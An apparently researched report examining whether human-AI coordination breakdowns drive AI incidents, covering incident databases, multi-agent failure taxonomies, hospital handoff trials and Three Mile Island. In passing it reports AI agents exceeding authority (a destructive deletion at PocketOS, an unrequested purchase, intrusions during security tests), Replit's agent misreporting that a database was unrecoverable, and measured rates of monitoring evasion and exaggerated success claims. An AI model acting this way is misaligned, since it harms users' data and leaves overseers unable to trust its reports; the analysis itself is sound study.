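Clinical research has concentrated on different problems. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* lists automation bias, in which clinicians accept a recommendation too readily, and alert fatigue, in which staff receive so many warnings that they stop responding. It does not estimate how often either leads to harm.

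One field study bears more directly on Bainbridge's concern about fading skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

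If the AI caused the fall, months of assistance can weaken a skill that ten minutes of automation left intact in Parasuraman's laboratory. But the study was observational, and the patients may have differed. The doctors may also have been busier, since the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Lost skill makes people less able to take over, but a missed growth is not a coordination breakdown by the working test, because the doctors knew that the system was off.

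### What incident databases record

Public databases cover many more kinds of AI than these field studies do, but their editors mostly work from news reports. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, accepts alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD monitor counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. It has a separate category, hazards, for events that could plausibly have led to harm.

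Each database groups articles about the same event into one incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database also has "variants", events that resemble an earlier incident in their causes, harms and technology. If ten customers lost data to the same agent in the same way, the incident count could therefore rise by one or by ten.

The databases describe harm better than they explain it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the labels that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has added to the AI Incident Database for the sector, the type of harm and the parties involved. The OECD's entry on the Irregular tests, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, has fields for industry, harm and the system's task but none for cause. Its AI-written explanation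 attributes the harm to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)", which combines a fault in the models with a mistake by people. The entry also lists the models' task as detecting unusual events, when their task was to hack.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Coordination breakdowns are hard to classify this way because the cause is often in the interaction between the person and the system. For example, someone classifying the PocketOS deletion would have to choose between Crane's misunderstanding of the access key and the agent's decision to use it.

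Wang and colleagues' analysis of 695 incidents is the closest thing to a current breakdown by cause. They used the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public repository, and assigned 1,142 labels from a list of twelve failure modes. The most common was "boundary violation", with 261 incidents, while "intervention or handoff failure" had 42. These counts don't mean that misbehaviour is six times as common as failed handoffs.

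Wang and colleagues deliberately included two kinds of event under boundary violation. In the first, an agent does something nobody asked for, as when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. In the second, a user has a false belief about what the system can access, as when Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. The handoff label covers only failed attempts to regain control after someone has recognised a problem, so a note lost between two departments would not qualify. It does include a companion chatbot that continued its sexual advances after users had rejected them.

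The collection is also incomplete. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 in total. The databases also overlap little. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six were in both. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a description of the public record, not of how often agents fail.

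### Failures among AI agents

The one-in-three figure that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025), which examined groups of AI agents working on set tasks. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the first version of the study, in which human experts studied five software frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 failure modes. The later version covers 1,642 records from seven frameworks, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled them.

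The category at issue is "inter-agent misalignment". *ToMAS* (2026) defines it as a failure by agents to correctly track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy, gives a breakdown of the category that adds up to 32.3% of all failures:

| Failure mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The agent's action contradicts its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
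| The agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| The agent doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| The agent restarts the conversation inappropriately | 2.2% |
| The agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| The agent withholds information | 0.8% |

Only three of these modes clearly concern communication between parties: failing to ask, ignoring input and withholding information. Together they account for 9.5% of failures, compared with 13.3% for agents disobeying the specification of their task or role. If only these three modes count as coordination failures, coordination's share falls from about one failure in three to about one in ten.

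Neither figure measures breakdowns between people and AI, because no employee was waiting for an answer, misreading a status or wondering who was in charge. The failures were unfinished or incorrect tasks rather than harm to anybody. The percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a group of agents fails.

### One hundred invented incidents

Even with perfect information about every incident, the result would depend on how coders record causes. Suppose an analyst has 100 incidents and knows exactly what happened in each. Some have one cause, while others have an initial cause and another that did more of the damage:

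| What happened | Incidents | First cause | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program gives a wrong result, and staff wrongly assume that someone has checked it | 30 | Component fault | Component fault |
| A manager misunderstands an agent's permissions, and the agent uses them to break an instruction | 25 | Coordination | Misbehaviour |
| An agent breaks an instruction, and a warning doesn't reach the person who could stop it | 15 | Misbehaviour | Coordination |
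| Two parties misunderstand each other, and nothing else goes wrong | 10 | Coordination | Coordination |
| An agent breaks an instruction, and nothing else goes wrong | 10 | Misbehaviour | Misbehaviour |
| A component fails, and nothing else goes wrong | 10 | Component fault | Component fault |

The same incidents then produce three different results:

| What coders record | Coordination | Misbehaviour | Component fault |
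|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 35 | 25 | 40 |
| Main cause | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Every contributing cause | 80 | 50 | 40 |

Coordination breakdowns outnumber misbehaviour when coders record the first cause of each incident, but not when they record the main cause. When they record every cause, coordination contributes to 80% of incidents but accounts for 47% of the 170 labels. Depending on the counting method, a headline could correctly give the figure for coordination as 25%, 35%, 47% or 80%.

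Analysts who record only the first cause of an incident tend to attribute it to coordination when the agent acts late in the sequence of events. Somebody set the agent's permissions before it ran, and an analyst who goes back far enough can usually find a misunderstanding there. Analysts who record the main cause have to judge which cause mattered most, and Amazon and its employees would probably disagree about that. Recording every cause avoids that disagreement, but it inflates the count for whichever category has the loosest definition.

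### Whether coders agree

Researchers often measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when coders agree often, if most incidents fall into one category. If two coders agree on 80% of incidents and each classifies half of them as coordination breakdowns, they would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.6. If each classifies 90% that way, chance agreement is 82% and kappa falls slightly below zero. Tang and colleagues therefore reported simple percentages. Their two human coders gave identical answers on what had gone wrong in 79% of episodes, but on the cause in only 65%. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly reports acceptable agreement on harms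 but only moderate agreement on failure modes.

Coders can agree more closely when they have good records and narrow categories. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of live AI services into four technical causes, with a kappa of 0.89. Wang and colleagues also reached 0.74 to 0.93, but they based their categories on observable events and did not infer what anyone intended or believed. A coordination breakdown depends on what people believed, so coders using a codebook that leaves beliefs out can agree without establishing whether one occurred.

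*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects 487 records and flags those where the agent's causal role is debatable. Its second reviewer could see the original labels, so the paper doesn't report an agreement figure.

### What the missing cases would change

Incident databases can't show whether coordination breakdowns tend to cause more failures. That is a claim about rates, which requires a denominator, and nobody knows how many tasks people and agents completed without trouble. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that researchers often have no agreed way to measure how often even a single agent fails.

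Researchers can calculate how often a problem occurs in logged coding sessions because they know the total number of sessions, but these rates cover only volunteers doing one kind of work. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, a research organisation, which found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. To calculate a comparable rate for coordination breakdowns in the same sessions, someone would have to ask the developers what they had believed at the time.

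Missing cases also distort the comparison, and not all in the same direction:

| Gap in the record | Probable effect on coordination's share of incidents |
|---|---|
| People quietly stop a failure before it does harm | Too high |
| An agent exceeds its authority and nobody notices | Too high |
| People never trace a failure to a misunderstanding | Too low |
| Journalists prefer stories about rogue AI | Too low |
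| Companies prefer to report a set-up mistake | Too high |

A failure becomes an incident only if nobody stops it in time, often because the person who could have stopped it lacked some information. Developers in Tang's study could see and correct many of the ignored instructions, so hardly any would reach a database. The failures that do reach one are more likely to involve a misunderstanding, which makes coordination look like a larger part of the problem than it is in everyday work. This matters less to someone interested only in serious harm, because the misunderstanding may be what turned a minor violation into an incident.

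Misbehaviour that goes unnoticed is a bigger worry. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions only because it searched its own records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what somebody has reported or volunteered, and that developers have little incentive to share some of what they learn about causes. Misunderstandings can also go unnoticed, as they did between the machine-learning team's meetings, and nobody knows whether hidden misbehaviour or hidden misunderstandings are more common.

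The available counts therefore don't justify the word "tend". Coordination breakdowns contribute to many known incidents. But in the largest set of ordinary sessions with coded causes, ignored instructions are more common than ambiguous ones, and over a quarter of the episodes have no known cause.

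## Trials of remedies

If coordination breakdowns cause failures, improving coordination should reduce those failures. The best trials of this idea come from hospitals, where staff hand over patients several times a day and make mistakes often enough for researchers to count them. Trials involving AI systems are newer and have mostly measured the quality of decisions and written reports instead of harm.

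### I-PASS in nine hospitals

The I-PASS programme teaches junior doctors to hand over patients in a fixed format when their shift ends. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, in which the doctor taking over repeats the main points. Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested it on children's wards in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, 2014).

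The doctors attended a two-hour workshop, did an hour of role play and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors learned to teach the method, watched handoffs and gave feedback. Posters and a logo promoted the programme. Each hospital also built the format into the software doctors used for handoff notes.

The researchers counted errors at each hospital for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. Nurses searched patients' records and incident reports and collected reports from staff. Two doctors who didn't know whether an incident came from before or after the programme then classified it. The counts covered 10,740 admissions:

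| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm caused by an error | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Harm that involved no error hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply easier to treat. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

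The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so other changes could have contributed. The nurses who looked for errors also knew which period they were in. Errors in taking patients' histories or examining patients fell from 43 to zero. Such a complete drop is suspicious and may partly reflect a change in how people recorded these errors.

The reduction in errors also varied widely among hospitals. The two hospitals with by far the highest error rates at the start accounted for about two-thirds of it. In the other seven combined, errors fell from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions, or 13%. Three hospitals had no significant change in errors, although handoffs improved at all nine.

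Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't prove what caused the reduction. They also can't tell which part of the programme mattered, because they introduced all of it together. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether Klein and colleagues were right to doubt that reporting back prevents many misunderstandings.

### Later studies of I-PASS

In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2022), Starmer and colleagues extended the programme to several specialties in 32 hospitals. The share of spoken handoffs with a good patient summary rose from 39% to 81%, and the share in which the receiver repeated the main points rose from 31% to 83%. Medical Xpress reported the effect on patients under the headline *Improved hospital 'handoffs' cut adverse events by almost half* (2022). Christopher Landrigan, one of the researchers, claims in *I-PASS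 Reduces Harm and Improves Communication* that harmful errors fall by 30% to 50% when hospitals implement the programme effectively, which typically takes two or three years. The word "effectively" could exclude hospitals where the programme made no difference.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging. In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit eventually adopts the new method, in random order, so researchers can compare units that have switched with units that haven't. *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness in the Intensive Care Unit* (Parent, LaGrone and colleagues, 2018) used this design to test a version of I-PASS. The trial covered eight intensive care units and 1,488 handoffs, according to *Standardized handoff improves ICU provider preparedness, reduces early morning order entry* in Becker's Hospital Review. Periop Leader reported that communication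 errors fell by 3%.

The trial provides no evidence that patients benefited, and accounts differ on whether it measured patient outcomes. A summary of *Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness* reports no link between the curriculum and length of stay, time on a ventilator or the need to reinsert a breathing tube. UW Medicine's *Protocol improves ICU patient hand-offs at shift changes* says the study did not measure effects on outcomes such as length of stay.

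Shahian (2021), in *I-PASS handover system*, discusses another stepped-wedge trial, in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. Handoffs improved there too, but preventable harm did not fall. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that surgical teams were still writing better handoffs after 18 months, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly.

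These studies show fairly consistently that doctors can learn to hand over patients better. The evidence that this reduces harm comes mainly from before-and-after studies by the programme's own developers. A benefit may also be hard to show in intensive care, because staff watch patients so closely that they can recover information lost in a handoff. The smaller trials could have missed a modest effect.

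### Crew training in aviation

Airlines began training crews in teamwork around 1980, after accidents in which somebody in the cockpit had noticed a problem but the captain hadn't acted on it. In one of them, in 1978, a United Airlines flight ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was dealing with a landing gear fault. The training, now called crew resource management, teaches crews to brief one another, divide tasks clearly and speak up when something seems wrong.

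In 2001, the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of such courses. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and worked together better in simulators, but the effect on safety remained unclear. Robert Helmreich and colleagues had argued in 1999 that accidents were too rare and courses too varied to isolate this effect.

Accidents are too rare for a trial of practical size to detect the training's effect on them. Suppose there is one accident per million flights and the training prevents 30% of accidents. For an 80% chance of detecting this effect, a trial would need about 150 million flights with trained crews and as many with untrained ones. Together, that is roughly eight years of the world's airline traffic. Regulators also made the training compulsory, leaving few untrained crews for comparison. Over the same decades, airlines introduced better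 simulators and systems that warn pilots when they are flying towards the ground, so a falling accident rate can't show how much the training contributed.

### Combining a person's report with a computer's log

When someone hands over a task, their memory of it may disagree with the computer's records. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure for combining the two.

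Thirteen university students played a game in which they fetched medicines and delivered messages for five patients in different rooms. They played for ten minutes, interrupted halfway by a two-minute memory puzzle, and then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game. A log recorded their movements and deliveries but not what the characters told them, so both sources were incomplete. The procedure had five steps:

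1. Software turned the log into simple facts, such as which room a patient was in. A language model rewrote the student's report in fixed phrases, which software then turned into facts of the same kind.
2. The system matched people, objects and places across the two sources. It labelled each fact as confirmed by both, present in only one or in conflict, and kept both versions of any conflict.
3. Software removed outdated facts. For example, a patient who had received a medicine no longer needed it.
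4. Software sorted the remaining facts by room and by what each patient needed.
5. A language model wrote the handover report from these facts, concentrating on unfinished tasks.

Bishop and colleagues compared each report with the true state of the game to estimate how much searching it would save the next player and how much effort its mistakes would waste. The procedure's reports saved a median of 549 units, compared with 159 for the students' own. Mistakes in the students' reports wasted a median of 136 units, compared with 46 for the procedure's. When the same language model received both sources in a single prompt, its reports saved about as much searching, but their mistakes wasted 180 units. The model repeated students' errors and invented facts that appeared in neither source.

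The paper also combines the two measures by adding the searching that remains to three times the cost of mistakes:

| Handover report | Median combined cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Student's own report | 1,151 |
| Both sources in one prompt, older model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 773 |
| Both sources through the procedure, older model | 370 |
| Log alone through the procedure, older model | 275 |
| Both sources through the procedure, newer model (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 233 |
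| Both sources in one prompt, newer model | 203 |

With the older model, the combined result was better without the student's report than with it, because students had misremembered names and places. That ranking depends on counting each mistake three times, a weight the researchers chose by hand. With the newer model, a single prompt did at least as well as the whole procedure, although the paper's discussion section describes this comparison as untested.

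The procedure may therefore matter less for accuracy as models improve, although it still makes conflicts between the sources easier to inspect. A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody continued the game using any of the reports. People, not AI agents, had done the work being handed over. The scoring also ignored practical advice, such as working on one patient at a time, which made up an average of 35% of the clauses in the students' reports.

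### Two versions of a handoff note

An invented example shows what a handoff from an AI agent might need to include. An agent is copying a company's billing records to a new database. At ten in the evening, it leaves this note for the night-shift engineer:

> Migration going well, about 80% complete. A few records failed but these are handled. Should finish by morning.

The engineer can't tell whether "handled" means repaired, skipped or deleted. At one o'clock she restarts a billing program that had stopped. It adds 200 invoices to a part of the old database that the agent has already copied. When the company switches to the new database in the morning, the invoices are missing.

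A better note would be:

> Of the 50,000 billing records to be copied to the new database, 41,200 have been copied and checked, 300 were skipped because they have no customer number, and 8,500 are left. This plan assumes that nothing will write to the old database tonight, which the billing team has not confirmed *(assumption)*. The agent may copy records, but it may not delete any or switch customers to the new database. Only the duty manager can approve the switch *(authority)*. The agent will stop if 500 records fail, if anything writes to the old database, or at 5 a.m., and the old database will then stay in use *(stopping condition)*. Please reply with what you will check first and whom you will call if copying stops.

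The engineer now has a reason to call the billing team before restarting the program. The request for a reply serves the same purpose as the last step of I-PASS, since a reply that doesn't fit would reveal a misunderstanding.

A complete note can still be false. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database, although he could. The record counts should come from software that checks both databases, and the agent's access key should not allow deletion, in case the agent ignores the note.

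### Deciding before seeing the advice

Someone who knows exactly what an AI system did must still judge whether its answer is right. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient high in carbohydrates. Some saw an AI system's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or click to see it.

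People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these three obstacles than with explanations alone, but they still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so the method may help least those who rely on AI to avoid such work.

Choosing before seeing the AI's advice helps keep a person's opinion independent of the AI's, which makes a second opinion more useful. It could also make people defend their first choice and reject good advice. In the formula for reviewing an AI's work, the reviewer would then correct more of the AI's errors but also spoil more of its correct answers.

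Having people answer before they see the AI's answer takes more work with generative AI. Choosing an ingredient takes seconds, but a developer who has already written a program has little need for the AI. Developers could instead write down what the program must do and how they will test it before seeing the AI's version, though this variation would need its own trial. Giving sources is a less demanding remedy. In an experiment with 308 people, published in 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the model gave sources, but explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

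Even a large benefit from these methods would be weak evidence about coordination, because they help people judge the answer itself.

### Proposals that still need trials

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes that, before building a system, designers examine each point where a person and the AI would interact and ask how the AI could fail there. The paper works through one example, an AI assistant for military command and control. The example shows how to apply the method but not whether it finds more hazards than older methods.

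Woods has long argued for displays that show what automation will do next. In the hospital example, a screen could show the nurse the next three bed assignments and how close the queue is to the length at which the agent stops asking for approval. Researchers could test the display by measuring how often nurses mistake an assignment for a proposal, with and without it.

Lindley and colleagues draw eight design recommendations from their studies of teams. For example, systems should show whether a goal is still current, who has to verify a result and why a team made a decision. They should also preserve useful disagreements and help people ask for clarification. The recommendations are plausible, but Lindley and colleagues have not tested them with a new team. As a reason for caution, they cite a study in which giving agents files of background information raised computing costs and did not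 generally make the agents more successful.

### From hospitals to AI agents

Keeping to the handoff format should be easier for AI agents than for doctors. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* says the programme's most evident limitation is sustaining compliance, and cites a study in which an electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96%. Software can block an agent's handoff until every field is filled in. Unlike a doctor whose shift has ended, the agent can also usually stay available for questions after the handoff.

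But a completed field may still contain a wrong answer. Doctors share years of training, so a colleague may notice that a patient summary doesn't fit the treatment. An engineer who didn't follow an AI agent's work has less to check its note against. Agents can also produce long notes with little effort, leaving the reader to find what matters.

Better notes would also do little about an agent that knowingly exceeds its authority, as at least one did in the attack on Hugging Face. Hospital trials are therefore a reasonable guide to failures caused by missing information, but a poor one to autonomous misbehaviour.

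#### The cost of more checkpoints

Every checkpoint can interrupt someone, delay the work and create another handoff. I-PASS added almost no time, but it improved existing handoffs rather than adding new ones. A new approval step can create a backlog, as happened when confirmation requests from Waymo's cars piled up during the power cut.

Suppose an agent takes 300 steps overnight and an engineer needs one minute to review each. Approving every step would take five hours, and she would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. If the agent needs approval only for the six steps that delete, publish or pay for something, the reviews take six minutes.

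Lindley and colleagues similarly recommend concentrating checks on what they call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on information that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread. These moments can be hard to recognise. The agent at PocketOS misjudged the volume it deleted, so it might not have asked for help if it had been left to decide when to ask. A rule that blocked every deletion until a person approved it would have caught the mistake if that person had checked what was on the volume.

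Dividing the work differently can avoid some checkpoints, and teams that split tasks between people and AI did better in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. A company could test whether extra checks are worth the delay by randomly assigning them to some of its agents' overnight jobs. It would need to measure the harm, the hours jobs spent waiting and the number of dangerous steps engineers approved anyway.

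## How past accidents changed the course of a technology

Companies and regulators often adopt safety remedies only after an accident forces them to. Some accidents are credited with much larger effects, such as ending the use of passenger airships or stopping the growth of nuclear power. Whether they had those effects depends on how each technology was already faring before the accident.

### How one early event can decide the outcome

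The economist Brian Arthur worked out how a small event could have a large and lasting effect. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models buyers who choose one after another between two technologies. Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from experience. Arthur calls this increasing returns. Buyers start with different preferences, but a large enough lead for one technology outweighs those preferences.

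Suppose power companies are choosing between two reactor designs, A and B. Half of the companies value A at 10 and B at 7.5, and the other half value them the other way around. Each reactor already sold adds 1 to the value of its design. Once a design leads by three sales, every later buyer chooses it, even those that initially preferred the other design, because 7.5 + 3 is more than 10.

Now suppose that an accident at an A reactor frightens the third buyer into choosing B, and has no other effect:

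| Buyer | First preference | Choice without the accident | A's lead | Choice with the accident | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | B | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | A | 1 | **B** | −1 |
| 4 | A | A | 2 | A | 0 |
| 5 | A | A | 3 | A | 1 |
| 6 | B | A | 4 | B | 0 |
| 7 | B | A | 5 | B | −1 |
| 8 | B | A | 6 | B | −2 |
| 9 | B | A | 7 | B | −3 |

Without the accident, A wins the market after five sales. With it, B wins after nine, although only one buyer was frightened.

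In this example, the accident decides the outcome because of the order in which buyers arrive. If they arrive in random order instead, and a lead of L sales settles the market, a design that is ahead by d sales wins with probability (L + d)/(2L). After the third sale, A's chance of winning is then 67% without the accident and 33% with it.

An accident after the ninth sale would matter much less. One frightened buyer would cut A's lead from seven to six, and every later buyer would still choose A. Even the companies that first preferred B would choose it only if the accident permanently lowered A's value by more than 4.5. Fear may fade, but a new safety rule or a higher insurance premium can make a design less attractive to every later buyer.

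This is an example of path dependence. But buyers in Arthur's model must choose one of the two technologies immediately, whereas a real power company can burn coal or build nothing. Arthur also expected most ways of generating power to have diminishing returns eventually and to share the market. His model therefore fits the choice between reactor designs better than the choice between nuclear power and coal.

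In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) applied the model to reactor designs. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Cowan argues that light water won largely because the US Navy had chosen it for submarines. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more, so the two main manufacturers had far more experience with light water than with anything else. According to one estimate he cites, completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by another 4%.

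Cowan says that engineers considered light-water reactors inferior to other designs. Whether they were inferior is hard to prove, because nobody developed the alternatives as much. In one early comparison he cites, a light-water design was the cheapest, but even its large advantage over the most expensive design may have been within the margin of error. In 1990, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised a similar objection to the best-known example of an inferior winner, the QWERTY keyboard. They questioned the evidence that its rival was faster.

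Later accidents did not displace light-water reactors. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that reliance on the design kept engineers from developing a safer one even after severe accidents. Arthur's model would predict this outcome when an accident happens after one design has become dominant.

### From an accident to a decision

Arthur's model leaves out politics. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland described "focusing events", which are sudden, harmful and learned about by policymakers and the public at almost the same time. These events put a problem on the political agenda, but Birkland found that the result depends partly on whether an organised group is ready to use the opportunity. In the United States, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation for earthquakes, but no comparable group existed for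 hurricanes.

An accident that puts a technology on the political agenda may not change the technology's course. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, discusses political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt's research on Sweden, which held a referendum on nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States. Nohrstedt concluded that Sweden would not have held the referendum without the accident, and that short-term party interests drove the decision to hold it. The government then decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but it also let companies load fuel into new plants. Most of Sweden's reactors were still running at the end of 2010.

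Accidents affect a technology most visibly through regulation, because a new rule can raise the cost of every later project. Lenders and insurers can have the same effect by charging more or refusing to take part. Governments sometimes prevent this. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the nuclear power industry's liability for accidents. Loss of public trust can also make politicians reluctant to approve even a project that meets every rule.

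Engineers may also change what they work on because of an accident or because they fear one. Cowan quotes the British engineer Christopher Hinton, who told a conference on atomic power in the 1950s that a boiler explosion had set back the steam engine by many years. Hinton wanted reactor designers to avoid setting back their own industry in the same way.

### The breakdown at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a water pump stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its core kept producing heat. Emergency pumps started, but workers had left a valve closed after maintenance, so their water could not reach the steam generators for eight minutes.

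During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed. A gauge reading also led them to believe there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before anyone shut a backup valve and stopped the leak, and about half of the core melted.

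The stuck valve was a component fault, but the operators' belief that it had closed meets the working test for a coordination breakdown, because they could have shut the backup valve within minutes if they had known the first was still open. The President's Commission also criticised their training and concluded that their mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious accident.

In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. As at Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency water, but their reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes.

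Devanney's *A Little Background* describes how Babcock & Wilcox handled the warning. In November 1977, Joe Kelly, an engineer at the company, wrote a memo suggesting that it tell its customers. Kelly worked in the engineering department, but Nuclear Services, a separate department, wrote the operating procedures and trained the operators. Someone in Nuclear Services replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency core cooling, sent a stronger memo. When the accident happened 13 months later, the company still had not given operators clearer instructions. It also had not told its customers that its relief valves had stuck open nine times by then.

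Devanney blames a turf war. If managers at Babcock & Wilcox understood the warning and dismissed it, that was poor judgement rather than a misunderstanding. But the operators in Pennsylvania never received the warning.

A further breakdown made the public more afraid. Two days after the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended an evacuation because of false information about a radiation measurement, then withdrew the recommendation. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks before the accident. The radiation released was well below health limits, according to Csereklyei. *Three Mile Island and the Exaggerated Risk of Nuclear Power*, an opinion article, reports that Pennsylvania's health department kept a register of 30,000 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and had found no unusual health trends by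 1997.

### What the accident did to nuclear power

The same article cites CBS polls in which support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident. By 1984, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power.

The accident also changed regulation. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), the historian J. Samuel Walker describes it as the most important event in fifty years of US nuclear regulation. The NRC required plants to show operators the actual position of a relief valve, which addressed the problem of the misleading light. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes stricter federal inspections and new organisations that the industry set up to oversee itself.

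It is much harder to say how far the accident reduced construction, because reactor orders had already fallen by 95% before the year it happened. American power companies ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*.

Koomey and Hultman (2011) conclude in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?* that other causes together mattered more than the accident. American companies made about 40% of their reactor cancellations before 1979, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only around 3% after the oil shocks. Power companies usually want 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times. In 1975 they had 35% more, so they had little reason to start new plants. Interest rates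 then reached about 20% around 1980, which was especially damaging for nuclear plants because they cost so much to build.

Koomey and Hultman find signs that the accident affected plants already under construction. The fastest projects that began between 1966 and 1972 took about five years, but construction times rose sharply for projects that began in 1973 and 1974. New rules may have forced companies to rebuild parts of half-finished plants, but the same companies had another reason to slow down, since they already had too much capacity.

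#### The 72% estimate

Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warns that an AI disaster could provoke a backlash like the one against nuclear power. It associates Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, but credits the figure only to "statistical analysis".

The most likely source of the 72% figure is Fuhrmann's *Splitting Atoms* (2012), which covers 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 and finds that major accidents substantially reduce the probability that a country builds a reactor. If the figure comes from this kind of analysis, it measures the fall in that probability, not in the number of reactors built. A country with a 10% chance of starting a reactor in a given year would then have a 2.8% chance. Even a large fall in many countries' small chances could have little effect on the world total, because a handful of countries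 build most reactors.

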